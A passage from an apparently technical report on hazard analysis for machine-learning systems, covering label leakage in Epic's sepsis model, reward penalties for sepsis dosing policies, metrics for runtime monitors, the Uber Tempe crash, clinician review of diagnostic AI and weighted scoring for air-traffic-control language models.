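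Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on University of Michigan records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the model had failed to identify two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, reported that earlier research on inpatients had found a precision of 12%, or about seven false alarms for every correct one.

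Part of the disagreement was about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Testing on held-out records labelled with the same billing codes would not have revealed the problem.

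A more serious fault concerns timing. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics and a blood culture. The orders go into the patient's record, and antibiotics are among the model's inputs. At 12:20 the model recalculates the score, which now passes the threshold. At 12:55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test on past records would count this as a correct prediction made 35 minutes early, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

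Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain traces of the answer. Held-out records contain the same traces, so leakage raises the test score and gives developers a reason to keep antibiotics as an input. But the hazard is untreated sepsis, and an alert that depends on the treatment order cannot prevent it.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then took each patient's highest score within each of three periods.

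| Predictions counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, the model did no better than chance, because its precision of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis.

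The AUC fell to 0.53 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood culture, but only to 0.61 for predictions made before they ordered fluids. The larger drop for cultures fits the leakage explanation, since doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop. The model also has less data early in a stay. The median number of orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. On this rough comparison, more than half of the drop would have happened without any reliance on orders. The study also covers only one medical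 centre, and a lactate test does not prove that a doctor suspected sepsis. But for a hospital deciding whether to use the alerts, the cause of the drop matters less than the alerts being uninformative before doctors acted.

Defenders of metric-driven work can point out that a metric exposed this fault. Kamran and colleagues calculated the usual AUC but changed which predictions counted, to test whether the model could identify patients before clinicians had recognised the illness. They did this without an STPA or a new score. In Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Tjandra argues that evaluators have to consider when in the clinical workflow they are testing a model. STPA's question about commands that come too late could have led to this test, but so could a conversation with a ward doctor. If nobody had asked about timing, a developer could have gone on reporting an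 AUC of 0.87.

### The sepsis model in 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe it as addressing earlier concerns about method. They suggest that the original's problems included its use of antibiotics as inputs and its use of non-clinical labels. The new version's developers used Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

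Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. They also repeated the check that the original had failed at Michigan, counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Version 2 still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order. This is good evidence that the new model does more than detect orders that doctors have already placed.

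False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because version 2 is unreliable for them. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of all cases. An alert might have added little for people who were already so ill on arrival, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of its cases could find that it catches fewer.

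The labels still depend on what clinicians do. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if clinicians took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient who died of sepsis that nobody recognised would therefore count as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. These labels cannot be used to measure how the model performs in the cases where a warning would matter most.

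Live alerts can also influence the labels, because a doctor who sees one may order the culture and antibiotics that cause the patient to be recorded as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after version 2 was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals while the model ran without showing alerts.

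The AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient, taken as the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole stay. When the test instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly test is closer to what doctors experience, since they receive alerts one at a time and do not know when sepsis will begin. In a simulation where each alert silenced further alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts blocked later correct ones.

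These hourly results may be unusually poor because the Boston hospitals had not tuned the model to their patients and the test began two hours after admission. Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for individual predictions over the next 4 or 12 hours.

The timing of the label may also be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median correct alert came less than five hours before that point. Eight cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they suggest that an alert can precede the label and still come after clinicians would have started treatment.

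An analyst could turn the hazard of unrecognised, untreated sepsis into data requirements under the AMLAS headings. These are illustrations:

- **Relevance:** for each patient, the test uses only information recorded before the first order that suggests a clinician suspected sepsis.
- **Completeness:** the records include patients who had no early blood count and patients whose sepsis nobody treated.
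- **Accuracy:** the label gives the time at which a panel of clinicians would have started treatment.
- **Balance:** the data include enough patients who developed sepsis in hospital to give them a separate score. (Wong and colleagues think the model is probably worse at predicting these cases than infections that people bring in from outside.)

### Guide words for collecting and labelling data

Analysts can search for unknown data problems with Qi and colleagues' hierarchical HAZOP, which treats stages of development as parts of the system and applies guide words to each. In one example, "incapable" applied to labelling means that some items cannot be labelled because the data are incomplete. This may lead to low prediction accuracy, and the remedies include a sanity check on the labels. In another, "part of" applied to data cleaning means that the cleaning is incomplete and leaves values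 in the wrong range, which a consistency check can find.

Both faults could lower a test score, but the labelling fault could also raise it. Suppose the people labelling pictures for the underwater robot throw out those that are too murky to label. The training and test data then leave out the conditions in which the robot is most likely to miss its dock, and the score improves. A team that asked what "incapable" would mean for the robot's journey might keep the murky pictures and find another way to work out where the dock was.

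Qi and colleagues also use "more", for too much data, as the counterpart of "less". They list "other than" among the standard guide words but give no example of it for data. Applied to the sepsis model, the three could prompt these questions:

| Guide word and stage | Question | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Less, data collection | Which patients have less information on record than the model needs? | No blood count in the first hour |
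| More, data collection | Do the records contain more than staff would know when an alert could still help? | Orders that reflect a doctor's suspicion |
| Other than, labelling | Does the label record something other than the illness? | Billing codes |

These questions are easier to write once the analyst knows the faults. An analyst who took "more" to mean only the number of records would probably not think of leakage, so the method still depends on someone who knows how hospitals produce their records.

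### Six data faults and their repairs

In the next table, we apply the same reasoning to six faults from the crossing, sepsis and kidney examples. We assume that the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, and some of the repairs are illustrative.

| Data fault | Does a held-out score show it? | Hazard it feeds | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few distant pedestrians | Only if the team splits the score by size and has enough examples | The car is too close to stop when it detects someone | Collect pictures from 50 metres and beyond |
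| No pictures in fog | No | The car approaches an undetected person in fog | Collect foggy pictures, or keep the car off the road in fog |
| Pedestrians without labels | Not reliably, because the test may count a miss as correct | The car approaches a person it has learned to ignore | Have a second person check a sample of the labels |
| Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion | No, they raise the score | A patient has sepsis that nobody suspects, and no alert comes | Remove the orders from the inputs, and test only on earlier predictions |
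| A sepsis label that comes hours too late | No, the test uses the same label | A patient with sepsis waits too long for treatment | Have clinicians judge when treatment should have begun |
| Too few women in kidney data | Only if the team splits the score by sex and has enough women | A woman's kidney failure goes unnoticed | Collect more women's records and report their results separately |

Several of these repairs could make the reported score worse. Distant pedestrians are harder to detect, so adding them to the test would probably raise the average miss rate. Removing late predictions lowered the original sepsis model's score from 0.87 to 0.47. A team that judges its progress by the score alone has little reason to make such repairs, and may wrongly conclude that they damaged the model.

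## Changing the model or the system around it

Machine-learning developers usually respond to a dangerous fault by improving the data and retraining the model. Safety engineers consider changes to the whole system and choose among them in a standard order.

### The order of choice

Safety engineers first try to remove the hazard. If they cannot, they change the design so that the hazard arises less often or does less harm. They then add protection that acts once something has gone wrong. Warnings, training and written procedures come last, because they work only if a person notices the problem, understands it and acts in time.

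Hong and colleagues used a similar sequence for their trail chatbot. For each hazard, they looked for controls that would prevent it, make it less likely, reduce the chance that it would lead to a loss, or limit the severity of the loss. With a language model's help, they found 10 to 15 possible designs per hazard, including many that a team thinking only about the model would have missed.

The next table applies the order to the car with the automatic brake. The entries are illustrations.

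| Choice | Possible change | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Run the vehicle only on a fenced track | The fence |
| Reduce it by design | Retrain the detector, change its threshold or lower the top speed | Test results that hold on the road |
| Add protection | Fit a radar that can brake by itself, or a runtime monitor that stops the car when the camera picture is poor | Protection that still works when the camera fails |
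| Warn and instruct | Sound an alarm for the driver, or forbid driving in fog | A person with enough attention and time |

Retraining belongs in the second row because it makes errors rarer without ruling them out. The National Academies committee expects that machine-learning perception systems will never be perfect. It treats a component's accuracy target as a compromise among the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. Changing the threshold is much cheaper than retraining, but it trades misses against false alarms, so engineers need to know how each would affect the car.

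A limit on use can belong in any row of the table. It is part of the design if the car's software will not start in snow, but a procedure if it is only written in the manual. The wind limit for the delivery drone in the RL-STPA study was weaker still, because there was nobody to enforce it.

Engineers can also change how the rest of the system uses the model's output. The committee gives the example of a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle should slow down and approach so that its vision system gets a better view, and at night it could turn up its headlights. This requires the model's confidence to be calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. A model with mediocre accuracy but well-calibrated confidence might be safer than a more accurate model that is confidently wrong.

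Redundancy helps only to the extent that the duplicated parts fail independently. Suppose a car has two cameras that each miss one pedestrian in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a hundred. If half of each camera's misses happen in fog that blinds both, the pair misses at least one person in 20. Pairing a camera with radar would work better because fog affects radar much less. The backup computer on Ariane 5 ran the same software as the primary, so the same error shut down both.

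The order is a guide to where to look first, but it does not rank every measure by effectiveness. A good radar, for example, may well prevent more collisions than another month of retraining. However, measures near the top depend on fewer things going right at the moment of danger, so engineers should have a reason for skipping them.

### A sepsis policy that changed doses abruptly

Sepsis can make a patient's blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The best doses are uncertain, and several research groups have applied reinforcement learning to past patients' records to look for a better dosing policy. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) carried out a hazard analysis of one of these published policies.

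At each step, the policy takes in 47 facts about the patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. In training, it gained 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if not. It also gained or lost smaller amounts as organ function and lactate, a chemical sign of poor blood supply, got better or worse. The reward did not depend on how fast the dose changed.

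Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant applied the guide words of SHARD, the version of HAZOP for software, to the delivery of vasopressors. They found six hazards, including no drug, the wrong drug, a late drug, a wrong dose and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so the body reacts to a change in dose almost at once. A sharp drop can cause a collapse in blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

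This hazard is easy to miss when scoring a model because most component metrics evaluate one output at a time. Two consecutive doses could each be defensible for the patient's condition at the time, but the change from one to the other could still be harmful.

The team then worked backwards through the hospital's workflow and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, including a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's arithmetic error and another patient's test results. Only five are in the learned policy or its development, such as a poor choice of inputs or a training objective that leaves out the hazard. Even a perfect repair of the policy would not remove the other 14.

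The main requirement for the policy was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice. Five supporting requirements covered the inputs, the reward, the cost function that training minimises, the training settings and the choice of patients. Jia and colleagues matched the original design to these five and noted that meeting them ought to satisfy the main requirement too. But when they checked the policy on 2,160 test patients, it did not meet the main requirement.

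| Whose doses | Patients with at least one change above 0.75 mcg/kg/min | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified policy | 170 | 8% |

The measurable requirement exposed the fault. The supporting requirements specified an "appropriate" reward and cost function, which almost any design can be said to have.

### The altered training objective

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for the jumps. The learned policies recommended a dose based only on the patient's current state, whereas a doctor also considers the dose the patient is already getting. A policy that ignores the current dose can move from no drug to the highest dose when the two actions have nearly equal estimated value and a small change in a laboratory result reverses their ranking.

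The remedy was to make abrupt changes costly during training. The original cost function measured how far the policy's value estimates were from their targets, with one extra term to keep training stable. The altered objective also has to penalise hazardous behaviour. A simple penalty of this kind (the formula is an illustration) would be:

cost = usual training error + λ × (change in dose beyond a set limit)²

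Suppose the limit is 0.2. A step from no drug to the second-lowest dose, 0.135, adds no penalty, but a step from no drug to the typical highest dose, 0.786, exceeds the limit by 0.586 and adds 0.34λ. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to everything else. The jumps continue if λ is too small, but if it is too large, the policy may raise the dose too slowly for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, which reintroduces another hazard on the list.

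The modified policy cut the number of patients with a large jump by more than three quarters, from 756 to 170. No ordinary accuracy score would have shown the need for this change. But the share of patients with a large jump is still almost three times the clinicians' share, and since the requirement does not define "close", a reviewer could reasonably judge the requirement met or unmet.

The threshold of 0.75 is also lenient. The typical doses at the five levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a move between no drug and the highest level counts as large. A step from the lowest active dose to the highest is nearly as abrupt, but at 0.746 it is not counted. A policy could therefore improve its result in the table by giving patients the lowest active dose before the highest. There is no sign that this happened, but counting smaller jumps would show whether it did.

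The test also replayed past records, so no patient received a recommended dose. In actual use, each dose would change the patient's blood pressure and therefore the next recommendation, just as steering changes the images a car's camera records.

### Penalties for four unsafe decisions

Two members of that team, including Jia, then helped to assess the AI Clinician, another learned policy that recommends fluids and vasopressors. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed the AMLAS guide in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so the team defined four decisions that nearly all doctors would consider dangerous, which were giving too little or too much of either fluids or vasopressors. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in 984,269 recorded data points.

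| Patient's state | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' decisions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal or high blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

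The original AI Clinician was already somewhat safer than the clinicians by this measure, choosing an unsafe action 20,079 times against their 21,489. The researchers found by trial and error that they had to subtract 30 points from the reward for every unsafe decision to change the policy. After retraining with this penalty, the model chose an unsafe action 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

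Some of the clinicians' decisions labelled unsafe were probably deliberate, since a patient with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure. Doctors also tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the records include some people at the end of life despite efforts to exclude them. Festor and colleagues did not examine whether the decisions they labelled unsafe led to worse outcomes.

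The retrained policy made only 6% fewer unsafe recommendations than the original. A penalty in training discourages an action without forbidding it. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, an account of the project for general readers, the hazard identified in the safety analysis was that no hard rules stopped the system from making obviously dangerous decisions. Retraining did not add such rules, but a few lines of ordinary code could, because each unsafe decision is defined by measurements and a dose. For example, the code could block the maximum vasopressor dose from being displayed for a patient with high blood pressure. Somebody would still have to decide what the doctor sees instead, and how to handle a patient who needs that dose.

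Festor and colleagues conclude that they made the policy safer without substantially impairing its performance. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. They point out that some fall was inevitable because the new reward includes the penalties. For the same reason, the two values can't be used to judge whether treatment became better or worse. Scoring both policies with the original reward would be a fairer comparison, although the values would still be estimated from patients whom neither policy treated.

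The researchers describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant for use as it stood. More recent clinical research has applied reinforcement learning to the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. Treatment that matched the learned rule was associated with lower mortality in several observational datasets. This is encouraging, but patients whose treatment happened to match the rule may differ in other ways from patients whose treatment did not.

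### Three measures for a runtime monitor

A rule that blocks a dangerous dose is a simple runtime monitor, a separate function that runs alongside a model and rejects or overrides outputs it flags as unsafe. Other monitors check for poor camera images, inputs unlike the training data, or outputs that contradict one another. Developers often score a monitor like a classifier, by how many of the model's errors it catches. This has the same weakness as scoring the model by how many errors it makes, because some errors have worse consequences than others.

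*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures based on what happens to the system afterwards. Each situation gets a safety score and a mission score, which measures how well the system does its job.

safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

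availability cost = average of (mission score without the monitor − mission score with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the model caused before anyone fitted a monitor.

In an invented example, a car without a monitor makes 1,000 simulated trips, completing 960 and having 40 collisions, all of which a perfect detector would have avoided. Each collision scores −1 for safety, and each completed trip scores 1 for the mission. Adding a monitor that stops the car when it detects a possible error prevents 25 of the 40 collisions. But the monitor also stops the car needlessly on 100 of the other trips, and on five of those another vehicle hits it from behind.

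The system now has 15 + 5 = 20 collisions and 860 completed trips. The safety gain is (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.02, the residual hazard is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, and the availability cost is (960 − 860) / 1,000 = 0.10. A developer who counted only the collisions the monitor caught would report a reduction of 25 out of 40, or 63%. The five new collisions lower the true reduction to 50%, and the system completes five fewer trips for every collision avoided.

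Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the system. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement and wait, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The measures also require someone to assign a value to a safe outcome, so the team has to write down assumptions that a catch rate leaves hidden. Those values can be hard to get right, and the results depend on the quality of the test scenarios.

### How well monitors work

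Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, a person stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, glare, noise or another disturbance degraded the camera image. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame, and an alarm stopped the car. The researchers evaluated the same monitor in two ways.

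| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By errors caught in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard as measured by errors, with very little downside, but it only halved the number of accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs ended in an accident, so the reduction was about four runs, far too few to estimate the effect precisely.

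Availability differs because a false alarm in a single frame loses only that frame under the first scoring, but in the simulation it stopped the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms came at random in 6.5% of frames, the car would drive for about 15 frames on average before the first one, out of a possible 220. The simulation exaggerates the loss, because a real car could set off again, but a single false alarm would still stop it. Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping would probably help, much as the aircraft system in Pai's analysis requires several detections of a sign.

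The same researchers tested a monitor for drones that must land in an emergency. The drone picks a landing area from a camera image, and the monitor examines the chosen areas at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when scored on rejecting bad areas, but about a third when scored on where the drone would actually come down. When the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good area can be dangerous. In some images, the landing was less safe with the monitor than without it.

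Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs can also miss them. According to the National Academies committee, a novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of known objects. But a network learns only the features it needed for its training task. If a new kind of object differs in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the detector will not flag it. Developers can test the detector on unusual objects they have held back, but they cannot know before deployment whether those resemble the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter.

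A detector that checks whether the car is inside its operating domain may depend on the same camera as the pedestrian detector. Fog can then cause the pedestrian detector to miss a person and the domain check to miss the fog. This is a reason to base the check on another source where possible, such as satellite positioning or a weather report.

Monitoring also rarely shows whether the model was right. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that true labels are often unavailable in use, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs or outputs instead. A change in the inputs can be harmless, and the model can still make a dangerous error on an input that looks normal. They also found that tools for tracking performance and input changes are more mature than tools for the responsible use of models.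 A team that buys a monitoring product may therefore be able to track its data well but still have to connect the results to hazards itself.

### Perception faults and system faults in the Tempe crash

Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe shows how a model's errors can combine with the design of the system around it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the test car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road.

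| Seconds before impact | State of the automated system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification is "other" again, and she is partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The classification is "bicycle", she is fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
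| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The changing classifications were a perception fault. The software did not account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, so better training data and a wider set of cases might have helped. But the car detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 110 metres away, and braking hard at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors had found an object.

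The unstable labels led to a collision because of a design decision about tracking. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and began predicting its path afresh, so it did not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. A tracker that kept the positions could have predicted the collision without a settled classification.

Uber's engineers had also added the delay deliberately, to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software held back its planned braking while it checked the danger or the operator took over. A rough calculation suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. The software was also designed not to brake at full strength when doing so could only soften a collision,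 not prevent it. In the terms used for monitors, Uber had reduced the loss of availability from false alarms but accepted more residual hazard, which it expected the operator to handle.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product, but the result suggests that an independent safeguard could have saved her without any improvement to Uber's model.

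That left the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when automation usually works also contributed. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. Arizona's oversight of such testing was also insufficient.

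| Fault | Type | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification | Perception | More varied training data |
| Path history lost when the label changed | System design | Track objects whatever their label |
| One-second delay | System design | Begin braking while checking |
| Volvo's braking switched off | Missing protection | Make the two systems work together |
| Operator watching her phone | Procedure | A second operator and live attention checks |
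| Weak company and state oversight | Organisation | Independent approval before road tests |

Any of the first four changes might have been enough that night. Retraining is the least certain, because the developers would have needed to anticipate someone like her, whereas independent braking could also have covered cases nobody had thought of. The company instead relied mostly on the operator, the option safety engineers rank last.

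### Human review as a safeguard

Many medical systems also depend on a person to catch the model's mistakes. In computer-aided diagnosis, a model proposes a diagnosis from an image, and a clinician has to verify it. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA to this arrangement in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. They treated the clinician as a controller who runs the system, asks for clarification, verifies the output and makes the final decision.

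The analysis identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. A clinician may accept a diagnosis without checking it, or may distrust the system so much that they ignore useful advice. The system may also show an explanation that is technically correct but does not match how the clinician thinks about the disease, leading the clinician to the wrong conclusion.

Some of the analysis is less helpful. One hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the clinician must not do so. Designers cannot build that constraint into the system, and telling clinicians to be careful is among the weakest kinds of procedure. The analysis also counts loss of trust in the system as a loss in itself, although a clinician should lose trust in a system that is often wrong. The six design guidelines that follow are more practical, and together with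 the unsafe control actions they suggest what a reviewer needs.

The clinician must see the patient's images and relevant history alongside the proposed diagnosis, and must be able to tell whether the analysis has finished and how confident the model is. If different explanations of the same output conflict, the screen should show the conflict. The clinician must also know what the system is for, which patients and conditions it was not designed for, and what its usual mistakes look like. A clinician who does not know whether the model's confidence is calibrated for similar patients cannot tell how far to trust a reported confidence of 95%.

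The clinician must also have time to examine the evidence, ask for more explanation and reach a different conclusion before treatment starts. Hagiwara and colleagues recommend keeping mental workload low and fitting the display to the clinical workflow, but do not specify how much time to allow. A hospital could estimate this. For example, a clinician who reads 40 images in a two-hour session has three minutes for each. Spending two extra minutes per image to check the model's reasoning would add 80 minutes to the session. If the hospital does not provide that time, most of the checking will not be done.

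One way to save time is to direct attention to doubtful cases. The prototype by Hagiwara and colleagues does this by scoring how well different methods of explaining the model's output agree. Low agreement can trigger a warning or a prompt to think again. They tested it on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the model had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.01.

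Hagiwara and colleagues treat agreement of 0.4 or less as low. With that average and variance, more than four images in five must score that low, so a warning based on this score would appear almost all the time and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. In their worked example, a score of 0.363 counts as low and leads a clinician to re-examine a mole that the model has confidently called a melanoma. Yet 0.363 is nearly three times the average, so the explanations agreed unusually well compared with those in the test set. A second score, which compares explanations by visual concept, averaged 0.70 and might separate cases better. The researchers did not test whether either score is lower when the diagnosis is wrong, and they acknowledge that explanations can agree on a mistake.

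No clinicians have yet tried the prototype, so its effect on their decisions is unknown. A hospital could assess this effect using the measures for runtime monitors, since a reviewer, like a monitor, can do harm by rejecting correct outputs. For example, if a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 60 of those errors but overrule 30 correct diagnoses, the number of wrong decisions falls to 70. The safety gain is then 30 cases rather than 60, and smaller still if the overruled cases were more serious than the corrected ones.

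The workflow that Jia and colleagues designed for sepsis would make such a test easier. The doctor records a dose, sees the policy's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A hospital could therefore count how often the policy turned a dangerous choice into a safe one and how often it did the reverse. Most advisory systems show their advice first, so nobody can tell what the doctor would have done alone. Recording the initial dose takes time that a doctor treating a collapsing patient may not have. The researchers intend to use this step in trials and drop it if the results justify trusting the policy.

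## Testing by consequence and judging the safety case

Developers who work from metrics can answer much of the criticism so far by giving more harmful errors more weight in the score. The score stays quick to calculate and begins to reflect the harm a mistake could do. Two papers from 2026 try this for air traffic control, where one wrong word can put an aircraft on an occupied runway.

### Weighting the words of an instruction

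Controllers give pilots instructions by radio, and pilots read them back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Both studies used large language models to turn transcripts of this speech into structured data. The model had to identify the action, such as taxiing or climbing, and details including the callsign (the aircraft's name on the radio), the runway and any condition, such as "after the departing Airbus".

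Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, used 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport, about 1.2 hours of traffic. Five tower controllers in Beijing rated how much it would matter if someone missed or misunderstood each kind of detail, and the researchers averaged the ratings into weights. The score for one transmission is:

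score = action factor × (weight of the details recovered / weight of all details the action needs)

The action factor is 1 if the model outputs the right action. If it outputs the wrong one, the factor is 0 for high-risk actions such as taxiing, 0.4 for medium-risk actions such as changing radio frequency, and 0.8 for low-risk actions such as greetings.

The follow-up study was larger. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, took 500 transmissions from American and European traffic and based their weights on ratings by 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. They also replaced the ordinary average with a geometric one, so that many small successes cannot make up for one serious miss. Their formula is very nearly equal to:

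score for an action = 0.00001 ^ (weight of the details missed / weight of all its details)

The 0.00001 stands in for zero. An action scores 1 if the model misses none of its details and 0 if the model fails to name it.

| Detail | Weight, Changi study | Weight, follow-up study |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Runway | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Taxiway | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Condition | 0.95 | 0.50 |
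| Frequency | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Controller to contact | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The two groups of controllers largely agreed, except about conditions. This may be partly because the Changi study covered only aircraft on the ground, where a condition often keeps one aircraft out of another's way. Models in the follow-up study also missed conditions more often than any other detail.

### One misheard runway

Suppose a controller says: "Speedbird one two nine, after the departing Airbus, cross runway two seven, then contact ground on one two one decimal seven." A model gets everything right except the runway, which it records as two two. (The instruction is invented.)

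| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 over the five details | Precision and recall are both 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Changi score | (1.00 + 0.95) / (1.00 + 0.95 + 0.95) | 0.67 |
| Follow-up study, ordinary weighted average for the crossing | (1.0 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0) | 0.60 |
| Follow-up study, geometric score for the crossing | 0.00001 ^ (1.0 / 2.5) | 0.01 |
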